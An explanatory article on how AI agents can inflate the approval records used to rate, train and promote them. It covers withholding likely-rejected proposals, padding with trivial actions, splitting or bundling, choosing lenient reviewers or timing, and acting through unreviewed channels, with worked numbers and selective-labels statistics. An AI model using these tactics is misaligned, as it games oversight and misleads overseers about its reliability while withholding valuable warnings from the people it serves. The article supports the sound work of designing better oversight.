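# How AI agents can inflate their approval records by choosing what to propose

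## What an approval record is and what it is used for

An approval record is the history of the actions that an AI agent proposed and the answers that people gave. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that uses software tools to do things like run commands, edit files or send messages. A bad command can delete a database, so many companies require the agent to get a person's consent before certain actions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in production use and found that 15 of them required such approval. Companies use the record to calculate the agent's approval rate, which is the share of its proposals that people approved. They use that rate to judge the product, to train the agent, and to decide whether the agent may act without asking. But the agent often helps decide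 which of its ideas a person sees, so it can raise its approval rate without getting better at the work.

### From a slow server to an entry in the record

Microsoft sells an agent that looks after servers on its Azure cloud. In the example that opens Microsoft's *Run Modes*, high memory usage has slowed down a web application, and the agent investigates. It could restart the application, move it to a larger machine, undo the latest software release, or do nothing and keep watching. Microsoft explains that the same symptom can lead to a restart in one case and a larger machine in another, depending on what the agent finds. All the actions that the agent considers form the *candidate set*. The agent is the *proposer* because it generates these actions and decides which to submit.

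A *proposal filter* then narrows the set of candidates. The filter can be a separate model, a numerical threshold, or a habit the agent picked up in training. In this example, only the restart gets through. It appears on an administrator's screen with a warning of 30 to 60 seconds' downtime and two buttons, Approve and Deny. If the filter had let nothing through, the administrator would have seen an empty screen and could not have told whether the agent had found no fault or had found one and submitted no fix.

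The administrator is the *gatekeeper*. If the gatekeeper approves, the agent carries out the restart, and if not, it stops. A second model can also be the gatekeeper. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a setting that sends requests to a reviewer agent instead of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as changing the reviewer without granting new permissions. Microsoft puts the two buttons only on changes to infrastructure. Emails, chat messages and queries to outside data sources go ahead without them unless the customer adds further controls, so there are no approvals or denials of those actions to count.

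The last step is recording the decision. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can export a log event for each decision to approve or deny a tool. The event also shows whether the decision came from the user or from a configuration file, which is useful because an automatic approval from a configuration file is not evidence that anyone judged the action.

Two fractions summarize what has happened:

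- approval rate = approved proposals ÷ submitted proposals
- coverage = submitted proposals ÷ candidates

Coverage can also mean the fraction of opportunities to act in which the agent submits a proposal. A log of decisions contains both numbers needed for the first fraction. It doesn't record proposals the agent considered and dropped, such as the larger machine, so nobody can calculate the second fraction from it.

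### Who decides what reaches the gatekeeper

In many products, a fixed rule decides which kinds of action need approval. By default, Codex may read files, make edits and run commands in its working folder, but it must ask before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. It must also ask every time it uses a tool labelled as destructive. AWS says developers who build agents on its cloud service can mark a function so that the agent pauses before calling it and the application asks the user to approve or reject the call. Under rules like these, the agent still chooses which action to propose. Microsoft's rule sends every infrastructure change to the administrator, but in the example above, the agent had already picked the restart when the rule applied. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit in its reviewer agent, which evaluates only actions for which an agent requests permission to cross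 a boundary.

In other systems, a separate classifier sorts the agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began moving to such a system, called "auto mode", by default in August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The user's own permission rules apply first, except for very broad ones. A classifier then checks the agent's tool calls, letting safe ones run and blocking those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user directly. If the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions manually. The user therefore answers far fewer questions than before, and those questions are not representative of the agent's actions.

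The agent can also decide when to stop and ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined half a million completed turns of Claude Code and used a model to classify why the agent had stopped. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is some evidence that it asks when it is unsure, although Anthropic warns that it may be stopping at the wrong moments.

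The textbook rule is that an agent should ask a person when acting would cost more on average than asking. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's decision is right, *c*<sub>w</sub> the cost of a wrong action and *c*<sub>ℓ</sub> the cost of the person's time. Acting costs (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>w</sub> on average and asking costs *c*<sub>ℓ</sub>, so the agent should ask whenever *p* is below 1 − *c*<sub>ℓ</sub>/*c*<sub>w</sub>. If an error costs four times as much as a question, the threshold is 75%. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured this threshold in eight language models, using recorded human decisions on matters such as loan applications and hotel bookings. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be and noted when it handed the decision to a person. GPT-5-mini switched from asking to acting at an accuracy of about 53%, and the smaller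 GPT-5-nano at about 91%. Most of the models also overestimated their own accuracy. These are not the newest models, and fine-tuning one of them on worked examples of the cost calculation removed nearly all of its errors. Still, a company that has not measured its agent's threshold does not know how the cases its gatekeeper sees were selected.

Products combine these methods. A rule in the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sends an action to a person if the agent's estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or it would exceed a spending limit.

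An agent's approval rate depends on whether it submits the proposals it is confident about or the ones it doubts. An agent that asks only when in doubt sends its gatekeeper the hard cases, so its approval rate may well understate its ability. Tab, the autocomplete feature of the code editor Cursor, does the opposite. Its model predicts the programmer's next edit and displays it only if its confidence is high enough (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). The programmer never sees the doubtful predictions and so never rejects them.

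### Three uses of the record

The first use of an approval record is as a product metric. Claude Code's dashboard for organizations shows a "suggestion accept rate", which Anthropic defines as the percentage of suggestions the team accepts. Swarmia, which sells analytics to software teams, gives the formula in its *Claude Code activity breakdown* as accepted actions divided by accepted plus rejected actions. It warns customers that accepted code may never end up in the finished product. The rate also depends heavily on what the agent asks about. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a single action but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so a change in the mix of requests would change a combined rate even if the agent stayed the same.

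Developers can also train an agent on its approval record. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, receives a score for the results, called the *reward*, and shifts toward the actions that score well. Training changes the system's *policy*, which gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Cursor, for example, handles over 400 million Tab requests a day and trains its Tab model on which suggestions users accept and reject.

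Such training can go wrong in two familiar ways. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the training measure without doing what the designers intended it to measure. A server agent rewarded for approvals might learn to propose restarts of idle test machines, which no administrator minds, and leave the failing production database alone. *Sycophancy* means giving people what they will approve of instead of what is true or good for them. The same agent might keep recommending a restart because its administrator likes restarts, even though the evidence points to a memory leak that a restart only hides for a day.

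The third use of an approval record, and the one with the most at stake, is to justify giving an agent autonomy. Microsoft's informal advice to customers is to start with approval switched on, observe the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then let it act alone on the patterns they always approve. Microsoft limits this advice to specific triggers and still recommends approval for production incidents and security alerts. Other organizations have turned the same idea into written, numerical rules.

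### The promotion rules as written

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) has the most explicit rule for promoting agents based on their approval records. The alliance, an industry body, published the framework in February as an open specification. It ranks agents at four levels. An Intern may only observe and report, a Junior recommends actions and waits for approval of each one, a Senior acts and notifies people afterwards, and a Principal works alone within its domain. To move up from Junior, an agent needs "4 weeks with >95% recommendation acceptance rate". *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), which the alliance released in June, builds the framework into a wider scheme for governing agents.

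The 95% acceptance requirement is only part of the first of five gates the agent must pass to be promoted. That gate covers performance and also requires availability above 99.5%. The second is a security review with a vulnerability assessment, a penetration test and a configuration audit. For the third, the agent's owners must show business value against a baseline. The fourth requires a record free of critical incidents, and the fifth requires sign-off from the technical owner, the security team and the business owner. The specification also lists approval fatigue as a main risk at the Junior level. It does not distinguish acceptance from correctness. The table of gates lists the 95% under "accuracy", while the description of the Junior level calls it acceptance, so a reviewer's approval apparently counts as proof that the agent was right.

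The alliance illustrates the rule with a healthcare IT team that had a near miss with an automated process that held too many privileges. The team's new agent began proposing repairs after two weeks as an Intern. By the end of the first month, people had approved more than 95% of its recommendations without modification. The team also tracked incidents and how much effort reviews took. The published account does not include the number of problems for which the agent proposed nothing.

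Approvals play a smaller part in AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, where software scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. The score places the agent in one of four tiers, from read-only access to full autonomy. The rejection rate for proposed actions caps the safety component, so if operators reject 30% of them, safety cannot exceed 70. A lower rejection rate raises the cap but does not improve a safety score that is already below it.

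The ceiling also has a fairly small effect on the overall score. If the capped figure enters that score, an agent that is perfect in everything else and has 30% of its proposals rejected scores 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 94 points. Promotion to the top tier requires 96, which such an agent would reach with a rejection rate of 20% or less. AWS relies more on evidence that does not depend on the operator's approval. The framework inserts synthetic "honeypot" cases with known correct behavior into a small share of live traffic and checks which tools the agent calls. Every new version must also pass adversarial tests in which a single unauthorized tool call blocks release. Promotion requires a high score across the whole window, but an agent loses its tier as soon as its safety score falls below a set floor.

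The highest number comes from the market research firm IDC. For work on governance, compliance and vendor risk, its *Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026) says human involvement can be reduced when, among other things, reviewers agree with the system's output at least 98% of the time. The number of cases must be statistically significant, and reviewers must not have had to correct any high-severity errors. IDC sets different signals for other fields. In IT operations, the field closest to the server example, the system must classify incidents more accurately than people do and keep false alarms within tolerance. IDC's six general conditions, all required, include a complete audit trail, explanations that reviewers can evaluate, and autonomy limited to the activity on which the system has proved itself.

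IDC also drafts a message that a system might send when it is ready for more autonomy. In the example, the system processed 1,240 invoice exceptions over 90 days and people modified 15 of them, so concurrence was 98.8%. That is a strong record if the system had to decide every exception that came in. If it could pass the awkward ones to a colleague, readers would also need to know how many it passed on, and that number is not in the message. IDC does want systems, before they ask for more authority, to disclose the situations their record does not cover. That would help, but the system under review would still be describing the gaps in its own record.

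### The agent picks the sample

All of these rules treat the approval rate as evidence of how accurate and safe the agent is in general and how ready it is to work unsupervised, though none is careless or relies on approvals alone. A rate measured on some cases supports a conclusion about the rest only if the measured cases resemble the rest, and here the agent has influenced which cases the gatekeeper measures. An administrator who has approved 96 of 100 proposals knows how the agent performs on problems it chose to raise, with the remedies it chose to offer. A skilled agent could produce that record, but so could a mediocre one that submits only what it is sure of, because every doubtful proposal it withholds is a likely rejection that is never counted.

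An agent can inflate its approval record without any intent to deceive, because a confidence threshold that a developer set for good reasons can filter out its weaker proposals. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. The accept rate alone doesn't show how much of that increase came from better suggestions and how much from withholding weak ones. An organization that promotes an agent based on its approvals has the same problem, because the agent chose the proposals used to compute the rate.

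## How choosing proposals changes the approval rate

Two properties of each candidate proposal determine how much an agent can raise its approval rate by withholding proposals, and what people lose when it does.

The *approval probability* of candidate *i*, written *a*<sub>i</sub>, is the chance that the gatekeeper would approve it. Its *true value*, *v*<sub>i</sub>, is the good it would do if the agent carried it out, minus any harm. The two can differ widely. An administrator may happily approve a restart that achieves nothing and turn down a correct recommendation that means a weekend of work. Let *s*<sub>i</sub> equal 1 if the agent submits the candidate and 0 if it withholds it, and let *N* be the number of candidates. Then:

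- expected approval rate = Σ *s*<sub>i</sub>*a*<sub>i</sub> ÷ Σ *s*<sub>i</sub>
- coverage = Σ *s*<sub>i</sub> ÷ *N*
- withheld value = Σ (1 − *s*<sub>i</sub>)*v*<sub>i</sub>

The first formula is the average approval probability of the submitted candidates, and it does not include their true value. Submitting one more candidate raises the rate if its approval probability is above the current rate and lowers the rate if it is below. An agent with a 95% approval rate therefore lowers its rate by submitting any candidate with a 90% chance of approval, however useful that candidate is.

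The same rate can also be split into two parts:

approval rate = *ā* + Cov(*s*, *a*) ÷ coverage

*ā* is the average approval probability of all candidates, submitted or not, and reflects how good the agent's ideas look to the gatekeeper. The covariance measures how strongly the agent favors candidates that the gatekeeper would approve. If an agent withheld candidates at random, the covariance would be about zero and its approval rate wouldn't rise. An approval record contains only the sum of the two terms, so a reader can't tell from it whether a high rate comes from better ideas, which raise *ā*, or from a more selective filter, which raises the covariance term.

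Researchers who study when language models should decline to answer face the same difficulty. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was surest of, so the first model's higher accuracy doesn't show that it is more reliable. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare models at equal coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered, and then separate better answering from better withholding. About 84% of the answers withheld by TruthRL, a method that trains a model to abstain, would have been wrong. An ordinary confidence filter did equally well, so TruthRL's advantage came from better answers. Zhang and colleagues could measure this because they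 had the correct answer to every question, including those the model declined. A company with an approval record has no comparable information about the candidates its agent withheld.

### A thousand candidates

Suppose the server agent generates 1,000 candidate proposals in a month. Of these, 600 are routine, such as restarting a stuck process, and the administrator would approve 98% of them. Another 300 are useful but contentious, such as moving a database to a larger machine, and the administrator would approve 60%. The remaining 100 are unwelcome warnings, such as a warning that the team's backups will not restore, and the administrator would approve 30%.

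If the agent submits all 1,000 ideas, it can expect 588 + 180 + 30 = 798 approvals, a rate of 79.8%. If it submits only the 600 routine fixes, it can expect 588 approvals, or 98%. The agent has the same ideas in both cases, but withholding 400 of them raises its approval rate by 18.2 percentage points.

To estimate the value lost when an agent withholds proposals, suppose each routine fix is worth 1 unit, each contentious fix 4 and each warning 10. These values are invented, but withholding proposals loses value whenever those proposals are worth something.

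| What the agent submits | Proposals | Expected approvals | Approval rate | Coverage | Value withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 798 | 79.8% | 100% | 0 |
| Routine and contentious | 900 | 768 | 85.3% | 90% | 1,000 |
| Routine only | 600 | 588 | 98.0% | 60% | 2,200 |
| Routine, contentious and 2,900 trivial actions | 3,800 | 3,610 | 95.0% | 97.4% | 1,000 |

An agent that submits only routine fixes withholds proposals worth 2,200 of the 2,800 available units of value. The administrator would have rejected many of the contentious proposals and most of the warnings, but the expected value of approved proposals still falls 63%, from 1,608 units to 588.

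The last row of the table shows *padding*. The agent's approval rate is 85.3% on the routine and contentious proposals. Adding 2,900 trivial actions, such as deleting empty temporary folders, raises the rate to 95%. These actions are worth nothing, but the administrator approves 98% of them. One more would put the agent just above the Cloud Security Alliance's threshold. In general, an agent with *A* approvals from *M* proposals can reach a target rate *t* by adding (*tM* − *A*) ÷ (*p* − *t*) actions that the gatekeeper approves at a higher rate *p*. Here that is (855 − 768) ÷ 0.03 = 2,900. The agent cannot reach IDC's 98% by adding more of these actions, because they are approved at exactly 98% and its other proposals at a lower rate.

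Padding also raises coverage, from 90% to 97.4%, because the trivial actions count as candidates. Coverage of the original 1,000 candidates is still 90%, with the same 100 warnings missing. A high coverage figure is therefore weak evidence if the agent can add candidates to its own list.

### Five ways to raise the rate

An agent has five ways to raise its approval rate without better ideas: withholding, padding, splitting or bundling actions, choosing who reviews a proposal or when, and acting through channels that need no approval.

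**Withholding** proposals that are likely to be rejected raises the approval rate by reducing the number of proposals counted. This could account for nearly all of the 28% rise in the accept rate of Cursor's Tab model. If retraining had only removed 21% of the suggestions, all of which users would have rejected, the accept rate would still have risen by about 27% (1 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.27). A real filter would also remove some suggestions that users would have accepted, so better suggestions probably contributed too. Such filters can still be accurate. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 66,329 logged interactions at a technology company to build a small neural network that predicts, before a suggestion appears, whether the developer will accept it. It was right 92% of the time on a balanced test set.

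**Padding** requires a supply of easily approved proposals, which coding agents have. They often submit work as a *pull request*, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge or turn down. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, examined 7,156 pull requests from five agents and found that maintainers merged 82.1% of those for documentation but 66.1% of those for new features. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 requests and reports a similar spread, from 84% for documentation to 55% for performance improvements. At the rates Pinna and colleagues found, an agent whose work was 80% features and 20% documentation would have a combined rate of 69.3%, which would rise to 78.9% if the proportions were reversed. A favorable mix inflates the rate whoever chose it, but it doesn't prove padding, because users may have assigned the documentation.

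**Splitting** a plan changes what counts as one proposal. Suppose an agent plans a server migration with nine routine steps and one contentious step, and the administrator would approve the whole plan 60% of the time. If the agent submits the steps separately, and each routine step has a 98% chance of approval and the contentious one 60%, it can expect 9 × 0.98 + 0.60 = 9.42 approvals from ten proposals, a rate of 94%. The contentious step is no more likely to go ahead than before. **Bundling** attaches an unpopular change to a popular one. If the two changes would be approved 30% and 98% of the time separately, their average is 64%. If the administrator would accept the package 85% of the time to get the popular part, bundling adds 21 percentage points. Agents and people also split work for good reasons, since a small change is easier to check. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) lists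 a pull request's size among the common reasons for rejecting agents' work. Whatever the reason for splitting, two approval rates are comparable only if the proposals behind them are of similar size.

**Choosing the reviewer or the moment** can matter more than the quality of the proposal. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 attempts by coding agents to fix slow software. The acceptance rate rose from 33% to 84% with the share of other agent-written pull requests that the same project had merged earlier. It did not vary in this way with the type of fix, its description, its tests or its measurements. Qi and colleagues also reran 30 merged fixes, and only 18 delivered the claimed improvement by their criterion. The study gives no sign that agents sought out lenient projects, but an agent that could choose would have a strong incentive to do so. Within a company,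 an agent might choose between an administrator who approves 95% of proposals and one who approves 75%. If it divided its proposals evenly, its approval rate would be 85%. If it sent nine in ten to the lenient administrator, the rate would be 93%. Jiang and colleagues found that a developer's past acceptance ratio was among the best predictors of the next decision, so the information needed for such a choice is often available. An agent could also raise its rate by timing its proposals if a gatekeeper checks less carefully at the end of a shift.

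**Acting through channels that need no approval** keeps actions out of the record. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's Codex. 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act freely. The other 720 went to a reviewer model, which approved 713 and denied 7. The approval rate is 99.0% if only reviewed actions are counted, and 99.93% if sandboxed actions are also counted as approved. Most sandboxed actions are there because the rules permit them, and asking about each one would make the agent unusable. But if an agent starts to favor unreviewed routes for actions a reviewer might deny, the approval rate changes just as it would if the agent withheld those actions, except that they still happen.

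### Two agents with the same record

An approval record can't be used to tell a good agent from a selective one, because both can have the same record. For example, Agent A and Agent B each look after the same servers for a month. Each submits the same 600 routine fixes, of which the administrator approves the same 588, and each withholds 400 other candidates. Agent A withholds duplicates and misdiagnoses, which are worth nothing and which the administrator would have rejected. Agent B withholds the 300 contentious fixes and 100 warnings, which are worth 2,200 units.

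The inputs are the same for both agents, so anything an auditor calculates from the record, such as the approval rate, a trend or a confidence interval, is also the same. Adding coverage to the record would not help, since it is 60% for both. Collecting more decisions of the same kind would not help either, because ten years of them would make the estimate of the 98% approval rate very precise but reveal no more about the withheld candidates than a month of them would.

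Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, calculate how much a record like this can establish, even with unlimited data. They consider systems in which AI agents decide which items a human assessor sees. The measure they want is *recall*, the share of all acceptable items that reached the assessor. If the agents pass on a share *c* of the items and the assessor accepts a share *p* of those, then

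recall = *cp* ÷ (*cp* + *H*)

where *H* is the share of all items that are acceptable but that the assessor never saw. Without further assumptions, *H* could be anything from 0 to 1 − *c*. Recall could therefore be anything from *cp* ÷ (*cp* + 1 − *c*) to 100%. For Agents A and B, with *c* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.98, that range runs from 59.5% to 100%. Agent A's recall is actually 100%, and Agent B's is 588 ÷ 798, or about 74%. An ordinary log omits even the number of withheld candidates, and without that number the lower limit falls to zero. Recall is also a generous measure for Agent B, because it ignores every sound warning that the administrator would have rejected.

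The range can be much wider. In an example from Chang and Zhang, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers submitted to a conference, and human experts accept 120 of the 200. Recall could be anywhere from 13% to 100%. The overlap between the reviewers' nominations can help narrow this range. Among papers that the third reviewer passed over, the first reviewer alone found 30 acceptable ones, the second alone found 30, and both found only 6. So little overlap suggests that all three reviewers missed many acceptable papers. If a nomination by one of the first two reviewers never makes a nomination by the other less likely, the three reviewers missed at least 30 × 30 ÷ 6 = 150 acceptable papers, and recall was at most 44%. That assumption can fail when reviewers specialize in different subjects, and an agent working alone has no overlap to measure.

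### The selective labels problem

Data have *selective labels* when an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. In the standard example, from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge grants bail, and judges do not release people at random. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a small-loans company that wanted to test an AI system on the company's past loan decisions. The company could look up whether a borrower repaid a loan that the system would have refused but a loan officer granted, but it had no repayment data for loans that the system would have granted and the officer refused.

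In an approval record, the label is the gatekeeper's decision, and it exists only for candidates that the agent submitted. Unusually, the agent under evaluation therefore decides which labels exist. At the loans company, the AI system was under evaluation, but the officers decided which outcomes would become visible.

Analysts usually correct for this selection by reweighting the data. If an agent submitted a quarter of its database proposals, an analyst counts each submitted one four times, to represent itself and three that the agent withheld. This method, called *inverse probability weighting*, works if submitted and withheld proposals with the same recorded features would have had the same chance of approval. It fails when the agent's filter uses information that is missing from the record.

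Suppose an agent could propose 200 restarts that would look identical in the log, with the same service, alert and proposed action. In 100 of them, the agent's diagnostics were clean, and the administrator would approve 98. In the other 100, the diagnostics pointed to a memory leak, and the administrator would approve 40 after seeing this. The agent submits only the restarts with clean diagnostics, and the log does not store the diagnostics. An analyst who knows that the agent submitted half of the restarts might reweight the log by counting each one twice, but the estimate would be 196 approvals out of 200, or 98%, the same inflated rate as before. The administrator would actually approve 138 of the 200, or 69%.

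Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, state formally that when a decision determines which labels are visible, removing the resulting bias requires adjusting for both recorded and unrecorded features. An analyst cannot adjust for the unrecorded ones, and an AI agent has many of them. It may read thousands of lines of logs and estimate its own confidence before proposing a one-line command, but an approval record typically retains only the command.

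Reweighting also requires that every kind of case have some chance of receiving a label. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that this requirement often fails even when the record is complete. In New Hampshire, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, which leaves no released defendants of that kind to weight more heavily. A strict proposal filter has the same effect. If the agent never submits a warning, the record contains no warnings to reweight, however many features it stores.

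An analyst might instead fit a model to the existing decisions and use it to predict the missing ones. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which this fails badly. Every borrower would repay, but the lender's model accepts only one of two types, which makes up a tenth of the population. The model is simple, and raising its score for one type lowers its score for the other. Trained on data from everyone, it can do no better than give both types an even chance of repaying. Retrained only on accepted borrowers, it raises their type's score and lowers the other's as far as its settings allow.

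When these requirements fail, analysts can still calculate limits like Chang and Zhang's. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, obtain exact answers only by assuming that whether an outcome is observed depends on recorded features alone and that every type of case has a real chance of being observed. They warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may overstate performance where it matters most. Bail researchers can partly solve this problem because courts often assign defendants to strict or lenient judges at random, so a defendant whom one judge detained resembles someone whom another released. A single agent with a single filter provides no such comparison unless someone else submits a random sample of the candidates it withheld.

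### When an agent should hold back

Much of the filtering described here is competent work, because a good assistant does not pass on every idea it has. Jiang and colleagues cite a finding that developers rejected about 70% of the suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and each rejection can break a developer's concentration. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for holding back suggestions in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They trained OpenAI's automated code reviewer and let it miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy tool. When the reviewer comments, programmers change their code 52.7% of the time.

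Their rule for whether a finding is worth showing compares its expected benefit with its costs:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

This rule can favor the proposals that an approval rate discourages. Suppose the warning about backups has a 30% chance of being right and would save 100 hours of work if it is. Checking it takes an hour, and a false alarm wastes two more. Its net benefit is 30 − 1 − 1.4 = 27.6 hours, so the agent should raise it. A cosmetic fix might have a 98% chance of being right but save only one minute, take two minutes to check and waste another five if it is wrong. Its net benefit is 0.98 − 2 − 0.1 = −1.12 minutes, so the agent should not propose it. If the gatekeeper approves whatever turns out to be right, an agent that proposes only changes with at least a 90% chance of approval will withhold the warning and propose the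 cosmetic fix.

Filtering is harmless when the withheld candidates are worth less than the time it takes to read them. Agent A filtered in this way and Agent B did not, yet their approval records were identical. Trębacz and colleagues had better evidence for their own trade-off because they also tested the reviewer on bugs that people had already confirmed. They could count how many of those bugs it missed, although the test didn't cover bugs that nobody had found.

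## How training on acceptance teaches an agent to hold back

The simplest way to build a proposal filter is to predict which proposals people will accept and hide the rest. Developers can run this predictor alongside the model, or train the model itself to stop making proposals that people tend to reject. Both methods raise the approval rate. Training can also teach the model to hold back in ways the developers didn't plan.

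### Hiding suggestions that people would reject

In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested a separate predictor on two weeks of GitHub Copilot records from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who had seen 168,807 suggestions and accepted about a fifth. The predictor estimated the chance of acceptance from the suggestion, the surrounding code and the programmer's recent actions. On test data, it could have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those.

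Programmers accepted 22.5% of the suggestions in the test data, and Mozannar and colleagues calculate that the filter would have raised this rate by 7.2 points. A direct count gives a slightly smaller gain of about 5.8 points. Out of 1,000 suggestions, programmers accepted 225. The filter would hide 253 suggestions, including about 13 (6%) of the accepted ones. That leaves 212 acceptances from 747 suggestions, or 28.3%. A more aggressive setting would hide 52.9% of suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. By the same count, it would raise the acceptance rate to 38% but hide a fifth of the accepted suggestions.

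No programmer in that study worked with the filter switched on. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) ran a live trial of a different filter at their research center, described in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*. Their filter decides whether to let a request through before the language model has written anything, using signals such as typing speed and how many recent suggestions the developer accepted. It blocked 768 of 2,190 requests, or 35%, and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%.

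Filtering can't explain that whole rise. Even if developers would have rejected every blocked suggestion, the rate would have reached only 18.4 ÷ 0.65, or about 28%. The trial compared one period with a later one, so developers may have got better at using the tool or moved on to easier tasks in between. Only nine developers used it regularly. The best predictor of acceptance was the developer's recent history of accepting suggestions, so the filter tended to withhold help from someone who had just rejected several suggestions, without checking the next one.

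### A reward that favors silence

Cursor considered a separate filter for its Tab autocomplete. Jackson and colleagues describe one that Copilot used in 2022, which skipped any suggestion that scored below 15% on a formula with 11 inputs. They decided instead to train the Tab model not to produce weak suggestions at all. In a simplified version of their reward, the model earns 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns on average

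0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only if *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximizes its reward shows nothing below that point. At a 10% chance of acceptance, for example, showing a suggestion earns −0.15 on average and silence earns 0, so training makes silence more common. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

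The same calculation works for any gain *r* from an acceptance and any cost *c* of a rejection. Submitting a proposal is worthwhile if *rp* − *c*(1 − *p*) is above zero, which means

*p* > *c* ÷ (*r* + *c*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the penalty for a rejection to the reward for an acceptance. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%, and if the penalty is 19 times the reward, it is 95%. The server agent's warning that backups will not restore, with its 30% chance of approval, would fall below both thresholds. The warning's value to the company does not affect the threshold unless the developer makes *r* larger for more valuable proposals.

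A threshold inside the model is harder to inspect than a separate filter. A filter that scores finished suggestions can log the ones it hides, but a model that has learned to stay silent may never write one. If the model always stays silent in some situation, training also gives it no evidence that it should have made a suggestion, because silence earns 0 whether or not the user would have welcomed one.

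The retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its accept rate rose by 28%. If both figures are relative and the model had the same number of chances to make suggestions, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The main benefit was fewer interruptions, which is what Cursor wanted. If users accepted 30% of suggestions before the change, they would now reject about 30% fewer suggestions.

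GitHub has published similar figures for three 2025 updates to Copilot's "next edit suggestions", which predict what a programmer will edit next. The last column of the table is the product of the two reported changes, again on the assumption that both are relative.

| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, retrained | −21% | +28% | +1% |
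| Copilot, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Of Copilot's three updates, April's had the smallest rise in acceptance rate but was the only one that increased the number of edits programmers accepted. Ranking the updates by acceptance rate would therefore put them in the wrong order for accepted edits. GitHub made the model suggest fewer edits in May because developers had complained about too many suggestions, so the update may have been worthwhile for reducing distractions, even though the total number of accepted edits stayed flat.

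### Maximizing a total or a rate

Tab's reward is a total, so any suggestion with more than a 25% chance of acceptance adds to it. Suppose an agent has five candidate suggestions, with approval chances of 98%, 90%, 60%, 30% and 10%. To maximize Tab's reward, it would submit the first four and expect an approval rate of 69.5%. To maximize its approval rate instead, it would submit only the first and expect 98%.

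Training on the rate pushes an agent toward that extreme step by step, because each weak candidate it drops raises the average that the others must beat. If it submits all five candidates, its expected rate is 57.6%, and the two weakest are below that average. Dropping them raises the rate to 82.7%, which puts the 60% candidate below average. Dropping that one raises the rate to 94%, which puts the 90% candidate below average.

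Few developers would use the approval rate as a training reward, but they create the same pressure if they pick whichever version of a model has the highest approval rate, or promote an agent once it reaches a fixed rate. Requiring a minimum number of proposals helps only a little, because an agent that must submit 50 a month can submit the 50 most likely to be approved.

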